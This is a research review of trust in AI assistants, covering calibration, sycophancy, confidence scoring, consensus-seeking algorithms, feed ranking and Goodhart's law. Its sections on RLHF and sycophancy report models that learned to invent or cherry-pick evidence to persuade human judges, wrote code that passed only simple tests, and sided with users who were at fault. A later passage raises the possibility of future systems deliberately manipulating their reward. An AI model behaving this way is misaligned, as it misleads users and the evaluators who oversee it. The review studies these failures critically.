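Ideally, $A_{\text{right}}$ would be 100% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ would be 0%. Suppose two assistants, Ana and Ben, each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Ana's users accept nearly every answer, while Ben's users are more selective. Anyone who rejects an answer looks up the question and finds the right one.

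| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All answers accepted | 92 | 80 |
| Answers looked up | 8 | 20 |
| Users' final errors | 16 | 8 |

The two assistants are equally accurate, but users trust Ana more, and Ana's users end up with twice as many errors as Ben's. A company that optimised for acceptance would still choose Ana. Ben's users are more cautious and do 12 more searches, which is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more to them than the effort of one and a half searches.

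The two rates are more informative than a single score. Ana's users make the appropriate decision 80 times out of 100, by accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would do equally well.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2023, in which people give their own answer before they see the system's. The test measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. It excludes questions on which the person and the system already agree, where relying on the system makes no difference.

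### Longer explanations

Making an answer longer can raise trust in it without improving it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from three language models. The questions were either trivia or difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each participant saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct.

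The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, then compared how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey most of it.

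In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

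The wording also affected people's confidence, which sensibly fell with "I am not sure" and rose with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants usually didn't know the subject, so when they suspected an answer was wrong, they had nothing better to replace it with. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Ben's users did better in the example only because they could look things up. Telling people that an answer is doubtful helps most when they have another source to consult.

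The participants received a flat fee and had nothing at stake in the answers, so by Jacovi and colleagues' standard the study measured confidence more than trust. The models are also old, but their age matters less for the finding about length, which concerns how people read.

### Wrong answers that persuade

If length and fluency raise approval, training on approval might teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained each model using an automatic stand-in for human judgement. They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

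In one version of the story task, the reward model came from public votes in Chatbot Arena. After training, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers, though accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, $A_{\text{wrong}}$, rose from 47% to 70%, so the trained model had become more like Ana. It had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story. The trained programming model wrote code that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on harder cases.

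Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story. Neither model could learn anything about correctness, so persuasiveness was the main thing training could improve.

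When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. They didn't rerun the human study or fix the other two versions, although they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of its problems. They don't dispute the general danger, and Carroll had also worked on the experiment in which models learned to manipulate simulated users.

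The original experiment is still evidence that when the people or models giving the reward cannot check an answer, training can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate, and that these answers can mislead human judges. Many users cannot check an answer about tax law or a rash when they click thumbs-up on it. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that training with competent, well-informed annotators makes models misleading.

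### Warmth and accuracy

A friendly manner also suggests that somebody can be trusted. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

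The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average:

| Type of question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
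| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In their summary, Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for questions asked without personal remarks.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, errors ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily miss the problem. The 2025 preprint *Training language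 models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* also reports that simply instructing two models to be warm raised errors, though by less and not as consistently.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that models became less accurate as warmth, a cue for trust, increased. They didn't ask whether users trusted the warm models more or accepted more of their mistakes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured trust directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that people trust sycophantic chatbots more.

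The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. A good nurse can be kind to a frightened patient and still correct a mistake about the dose. If the training examples contained few warm replies that disagreed with the user, the models may have learned to associate warmth with agreement. Adding such examples would be an inexpensive way to test this.

### Scoring stated confidence

A chatbot can deserve more trust by being right more often, or by letting people know when it is likely to be wrong. One way to do the latter is to state a probability with each answer. Developers then need a score that rewards honest probabilities. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

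$$B=(q-o)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated probability that the answer is right, and $o$ is 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right about a certain kind of question. Its average score depends on what it states:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
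| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest statement gets the best average. This holds for any true probability $p$, because the average score works out as

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the chatbot states, and the second is smallest when $q=p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

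Plausible alternatives often lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $o$, the chatbot in the table would average a penalty of 0.42 for honestly stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues' payments to the students who judged programs had the same flaw. A student who claimed full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong. Someone who was only 60% sure would therefore earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues had wanted to discourage hedging, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

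The Brier score also rewards resolution. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check. Its average score is 0.16. If it could identify half its answers as 98% likely to be right and the other half as 62% likely, its average would improve to about 0.13.

If the score is the only training reward, a chatbot can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be absurd and stating a confidence of 0%. In 2025 Damani and colleagues at MIT fixed this by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. The chatbot then earns the most on average by stating the true probability $p$ that its answer is right. Its average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On questions that required combining several facts, a model trained only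 for correctness was right 63% of the time and claimed near certainty throughout. With the new reward, accuracy was almost the same, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3.

This method needs questions with known answers, and it doesn't guarantee that users will respond to the numbers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to uncertainty expressed in words. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with an AI system's help. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

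### Admitting ignorance and citing sources

Sometimes a chatbot's most useful response is "I don't know." Most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses always does at least as well as one that abstains. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% confident would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% confident would gain 0.2.

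OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Users may agree with that ranking if they mostly notice the refusals. An assistant that declines half their questions annoys them immediately, while a wrong answer annoys them only once they discover the error. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the people who rate responses for preference training tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. If a developer teaches a model to admit doubt, later training on ordinary preferences may undo some of that work.

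Citing sources can let people check an answer without making the chatbot sound unsure. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to a doctor who cites respected studies. Patients don't need to understand the studies in full, but they do need to know that the studies exist and support the advice. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines and found that only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. The responses that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

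Citations can also raise trust in answers they don't support. In an experiment published in 2025, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for the number of citations, or for how reassuring users found them, would therefore reward irrelevant citations too. It would be better to reward the share of claims that the cited page supports, which another model or a paid checker can assess.

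### Whether trust should be a target at all

O'Neill's argument suggests that a developer shouldn't aim at trust directly. Users give or withhold trust, and it benefits them only when they place it well. The developer can make a system reliable, provide evidence of that, and let users decide whether to trust it. The experiments on length, warmth and citations support this view, since each found a way to make a system look more trustworthy that is easier than making it so. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about mentors and therapists, who earn trust by being willing to say unwelcome things.

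The opposing argument is that a reliable system doesn't help people who refuse to use it. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of some type of question, and people on their own are right about 70%. If they accept 40% of its answers, chosen more or less at random, and otherwise use their own judgement, they will be right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer would give them 15 more right answers in every 100. O'Neill herself gives the example of parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles.

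Good performance doesn't automatically produce trust. O'Neill observes that British institutions accepted more audits, targets and inspections over twenty or thirty years, while trust generally declined in polls. Part of her explanation is that these systems often produced information that ordinary people couldn't use. Similarly, a long technical report on a model's safety is hard to use for someone wondering whether to believe its answer about a drug dose. Lee and See suggest showing people how a system has performed in the past, and in which situations. They think a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand when to rely on it.

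Both sides can accept Lee and See's advice to design for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. This means raising $A_{\text{right}}$ while lowering $A_{\text{wrong}}$, and counting a rise in overall acceptance as an improvement only if it comes from right answers. Accuracy has to remain a separate goal. If a system is right 90% of the time and people accept 60% of its answers, a developer told only to match the two rates could do so by making the system less accurate.

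Developers can apply these measures to questions about drug doses, tax rules and computer programs. But when a user asks whether a friend's remark was meant as an insult, there may be no answer to score against, and the friend might dispute whatever the chatbot says.

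## Reconciliation as a target

People often ask chatbots about quarrels with a friend, partner or relative. Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattering answers make people less willing to reconcile, in experiments published in *Science* in March 2026. Other researchers have tried to reduce hostility between groups, such as supporters of rival parties, by changing what a feed shows or by having a language model draft statements that both sides can accept.

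### Two people and one chatbot

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster every time, but 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended for two years, to a girlfriend, to be unemployed. The model replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

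In the main experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict of their own, for instance over excluding somebody or meddling in somebody else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic version, instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", or a version instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

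Afterwards, people rated how right they had been. Willingness to repair the relationship combined three ratings: whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it would not happen again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a single reply. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and the other varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. The table shows how many points the sycophantic version added or removed, with 95% confidence intervals for the live chat. Trust was rated from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

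| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
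| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The same behaviour therefore raised three things that companies might optimise (approval, stated trust and intended use) and lowered willingness to repair. A company that saw only the last four rows would conclude that the sycophantic version was better. In the live chat, willingness to repair was about 10% lower with that version, and people's belief that they were in the right was 25% higher. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, and found that 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

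One reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. A friendly tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People trusted advice more when they thought it came from a human, but believing that an AI had written it made no detectable difference to either outcome, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect users. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

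The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could come partly from the critical version talking people into apologies. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and the critical version was instructed to say the user was wrong whatever had happened, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. A more useful comparison might be with a chatbot that asks what the other person would say about the quarrel. The study also recorded intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show whether anyone made up.

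In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University considers sycophancy a predictable result of training on users' preferences. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues discuss which people a chatbot should be compared with, and defend their choice of strangers with no stake in the dispute on the grounds that many users see chatbots as neutral. They write that it is an open question whether a close friend would side with the user more or less often than a stranger.

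### Approval from both sides

In 2023, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn proposed that designers should build "bridging systems", which increase understanding and trust between groups in conflict. The idea covers feeds, online consultations and meetings with a human facilitator, since all of these direct people's attention to some things and away from others. Ovadya and Thorburn want people to be able to argue, and where possible cooperate, without treating one another as enemies, but they don't aim to make everyone agree.

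Ovadya and Thorburn discuss several signals a feed could rank by, including approval from people who normally disagree, answers to surveys about the other side, and features of the text such as contempt or curiosity. Simply showing people more posts from their opponents is a doubtful method, because some research has found it can increase hostility.

The best-known system that ranks by approval across a divide is Community Notes, which Twitter began testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. Twitter at first showed notes that at least 84% of ratings called helpful, but a large group on one side could push a note over that threshold. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

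$$\hat{r}_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The baseline $\mu$ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general, and $i_u$ reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of disagreement, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term $i_n$ captures any helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and only this term determines whether the public sees the note.

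Suppose a left-wing politician's post about crime has two notes. One links to official figures, and the other mocks the politician. Of 100 raters, 90 lean right ($f_u=+1$) and 10 lean left ($f_u=-1$), and all rate with average generosity ($i_u=0$).

| | Note with figures | Mocking note |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $\mu$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Note term, $i_n$ | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Note's viewpoint, $f_n$ | 0 | 0.50 |
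| Predicted rating, right-leaning rater | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Predicted rating, left-leaning rater | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Average over all 100 raters | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The 84% rule would have shown the mocking note but not the note with figures. The new algorithm showed notes with a note term of at least 0.40, so it would have shown the note with figures instead. It would have labelled the mocking note "needs more ratings", the label for note terms between −0.08 and 0.40.

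The algorithm infers all these terms, including which raters lean left or right, from the ratings alone. It does so by minimising the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on large terms. The penalty is five times as heavy for the baseline, rater and note terms as for the viewpoint factors. If only right-leaning raters had seen the mocking note and all had liked it, their ratings would be 0.60 above the baseline, and the algorithm would minimise the penalty by attributing 0.50 of that to viewpoint and 0.10 to the note. A note gets a high note term when people with different viewpoints like it, because viewpoint can't then explain the approval.

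After a first round of scoring, the algorithm also drops raters whose early ratings matched the eventual label less than 66% of the time. This filter guards against careless raters, but it gives the others a reason to guess the consensus.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys. In a December 2021 survey covering only 38 notes, seeing notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. In a later A/B test, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. These are good results for correcting false claims, but the surveys did not measure whether Democrats and Republicans thought better of one another.

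Waiting for both sides also takes time, and a false post can spread in the meantime. A public comment published by Meta's Oversight Board (2025) found that notes appeared slowly. It also reported that X began testing a new way of combining ratings in November 2025.

### Drafting statements for agreement

A language model can write a statement for both sides, so a volunteer doesn't have to. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, asked people for written opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. The system picked the draft with the best predicted agreement for the group as a whole. People preferred its statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members'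 opinions out, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

Tessler and colleagues developed this into the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published it in *Science* in 2024. Group members criticise a first group statement, and the model then revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator, which is a modest lead. Members' views also moved closer together. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

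A statement can win agreement and still be wrong. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, the Habermas Machine doesn't give participants any information. If everyone in a group overestimates how much a policy costs, the statement may repeat their mistake.

Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation in which people reason for themselves. On this reading, Habermas never wanted discussions steered towards consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives a more modest account of the goal, in which "common ground" can consist of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without personally believing them. Once a group agrees on what it disagrees about, it can vote or negotiate.

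This work still requires people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which would save time. But if two neighbours' representatives settle a dispute over a fence, the neighbours haven't had to listen to each other, and listening may be what repairs the relationship.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which more than 100 peace activists used similar methods between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The activists came from three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The researchers ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups.

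Each group first met separately, and participants listed acts they would never commit and acts they would not accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians among the things they would not do. The organisers shared such matches with everyone before the joint dialogue to build trust.

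In the dialogues, people answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. The organisers then looked for answers with support on every side, using the Community Notes formula and a simpler measure:

$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_{G}\,a(s,G)$$

Here $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$. The score is the share in the group that agrees least, so a side can't raise a statement's score just by bringing more people. Suppose 100 people from one side and 20 from the other take part. A statement with 95% support in the large group and 30% in the small one has 84% support overall but scores only 30%. A statement with 75% and 70% support has 74% overall but scores 70%, so it ranks higher.

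GPT-4 condensed the selected answers into short statements in a few hours, a job that can take months of negotiation. Native speakers checked the wording in Hebrew, Arabic and English, and representatives of each side reviewed it. Everyone then voted on the final statements, with no AI involved in the count.

About 120 people took part in the joint phase, which produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. All three groups ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84% support in every group. The statement recognising both peoples' right to self-determination had the most support, at 96%, and the one calling for an end to the occupation and to the expansion of settlements had the least.

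The participants had already chosen to work for peace, and Konya and colleagues warn against treating them as representative of Israelis or Palestinians. They call the project a case study because it had no control group, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms helped or whether the same people would have reached similar statements with a good facilitator and an interpreter. But many of those involved doubted at the time that a joint dialogue was possible, and the dialogue produced a letter that the Alliance could take to governments.

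### Feeds that favour constructive posts

Feeds reach far more people than organised dialogues. In 2023, Jia and colleagues scored posts for the eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues later used on X, and moved high-scoring posts down a simulated feed. This reduced participants' animosity towards the other party by about 0.25 standard deviations.

*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that ranking constructive and curious comments higher made discussions below news articles seem more respectful and trustworthy.

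The largest test so far ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
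|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing, for example, compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which people defied political stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties' supporters | Not significant |
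| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's recent growth. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. However, the 2.1-point change was only in warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5-point change came from people feeling cooler towards their own.

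The alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, empathy with opponents, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, although general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Polarisation fell about a tenth as much as Jia and colleagues found in a simulated feed. One reason may be that the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

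The effect on engagement was small. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that combined bridging with less toxicity had no significant effect on people's experiences, so it looks like the most promising of the five. However, its effect on polarisation was not distinguishable from that of bridging alone.

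Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. This is plausible, given that Facebook's staff believed they saw a shift toward more divisive posts after 2018, but neither this experiment nor Meta's could test it.

### When agreement is the wrong aim

Requiring both sides to approve can protect whoever benefits from things as they are. Suppose a factory is polluting a river and the people downstream want it to stop. The owner and the residents might both approve a call for more research, and the pollution would continue during the research. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's related argument that the choice of what to optimise and how to combine opinions already contains a view of what deliberation is for.

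The project with peacebuilders shows some ways to limit this problem. Konya and colleagues gave each group equal weight, and asked Israeli Jews to go first because they belonged to the more powerful side. They also gave Palestinian citizens of Israel a say as a separate group, since a simple division into Israelis and Palestinians would have hidden their views. But somebody has to decide which groups count. If left and right share a prejudice against a small minority, a system that counts only left and right as groups will reward posts that express it.

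Rewarding agreement can also favour bland content, since almost everyone likes a video of a puppy and hardly anyone opposes "peace". Konya and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour vague statements, and suggest combining agreement with a measure of how concrete a statement is. The Diverse Approval feed tried to avoid the problem by requiring its replacement posts to be about political or social issues. The peacebuilders' call to end the occupation shows that a specific demand can still win agreement, at least among people who already share many values.

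In some relationships, repair would be a mistake. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair partly by agreement with the statement "I should change certain aspects of myself". If someone's partner is violent, strong agreement would be a bad sign, and a chatbot rewarded for increasing it could do serious harm. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, so their results don't support such a reward in general. A safer target would be whether the chatbot helps people consider the other person's point of view, since someone can understand why a friend lied to them and still end the friendship. The chatbot would also need to check for abuse before suggesting an apology.

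Groups can also have good reasons to stay in conflict. A post about a wrongful arrest may express justified moral outrage, and a feed that ranks outrage lower would show that post to fewer people. Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflicts constructive rather than eliminate them. Their measures fit that aim only partly, because a lower polarisation score doesn't show whether any grievance was put right.

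Finally, people may say they feel warmer without behaving differently, or the warmth may fade. In 2024, Voelkel and colleagues published a test of 25 short treatments, one of which reduced animosity towards the other party but increased support for partisan violence. One-off treatments shift feelings by an average of 5.4 points, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but the reviewers doubted that such gains last. A change to a feed has a smaller effect but can stay in place indefinitely. To find out whether the effect lasts without the change, researchers could restore the usual ranking for half the participants and survey everyone again months later.

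## Why the intended target resists measurement

Surveys of warmth towards opponents, thumbs-up ratings and minutes of use are all proxies for something nobody can record directly. Better data would narrow the gap between these proxies and what people want, but simple mathematical models suggest that some of the gap would remain.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. It uses $G$ for the goal, such as how much a reply helps, and $M$ for the measure, such as a reward model's score. A developer can't observe $G$, so they keep the replies with a high $M$.

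In the regressional form, $M$ is $G$ plus random error. A reply with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, such as a generous rater. If $G$ and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of $G$ for a given $M$ is half of $M$. When a developer generates 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is about 4.6 on average, but the reply's true quality is only about 2.3.

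Every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount each score. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 for jokes and 0.7 for plain answers, a joke that scores 4 has an expected quality of 0.8, compared with about 1.3 for a plain answer that scores 2.

Very large errors in a reward model are more dangerous than small ones. If the model occasionally gives nonsense an enormous score, a developer who searches through enough replies will eventually find the nonsense and choose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often such extreme errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

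The extremal form appears when optimisation pushes $M$ beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Sometimes the developer's model of the relationship between $M$ and the target was always too simple. If raters compared replies of 50 to 200 words and preferred the longer ones, a reward model might learn that longer is better, which is wrong at 2,000 words. In other cases the relationship itself changes. Between five and thirty minutes a day, extra time with a companion app might mostly reflect enjoyment, but at ten hours a day it might reflect having nobody else to talk to. Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot seems to have failed in the extremal way, by moving towards replies on which its reward model had little data.

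In the causal form, $M$ and $G$ are correlated, but raising $M$ doesn't raise $G$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Hearts may have predicted that Meta's users would return because satisfied users did both, but a chatbot can earn hearts by saying goodbye without satisfying anyone. More records of past behaviour won't reveal this mistake, so a developer has to change $M$ in an experiment and see what happens to $G$.

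The adversarial form involves somebody else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly invented story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. If a developer rewards a chatbot for citing pages that look like medical sources, supplement sellers have a reason to make their pages look that way. The chatbot could also become the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it studied as too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, but suggests that later systems might do so and that its measured trends might then no longer hold.

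### Values left out of the objective

An accurate measure can still do harm if it covers only some of the things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a recommender whose designer values four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Diversity and wellbeing are hard to measure, so the company maximises only revenue plus quality. With a made-up starting point, the system might pass through these states:

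| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Company's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the middle, the objective and total value rise together, so a company that compared them then would conclude that the objective was a good proxy. After that, the losses in diversity and wellbeing outweigh further gains in revenue and quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that optimising for any two of the four attributes eventually leaves total value below where it started.

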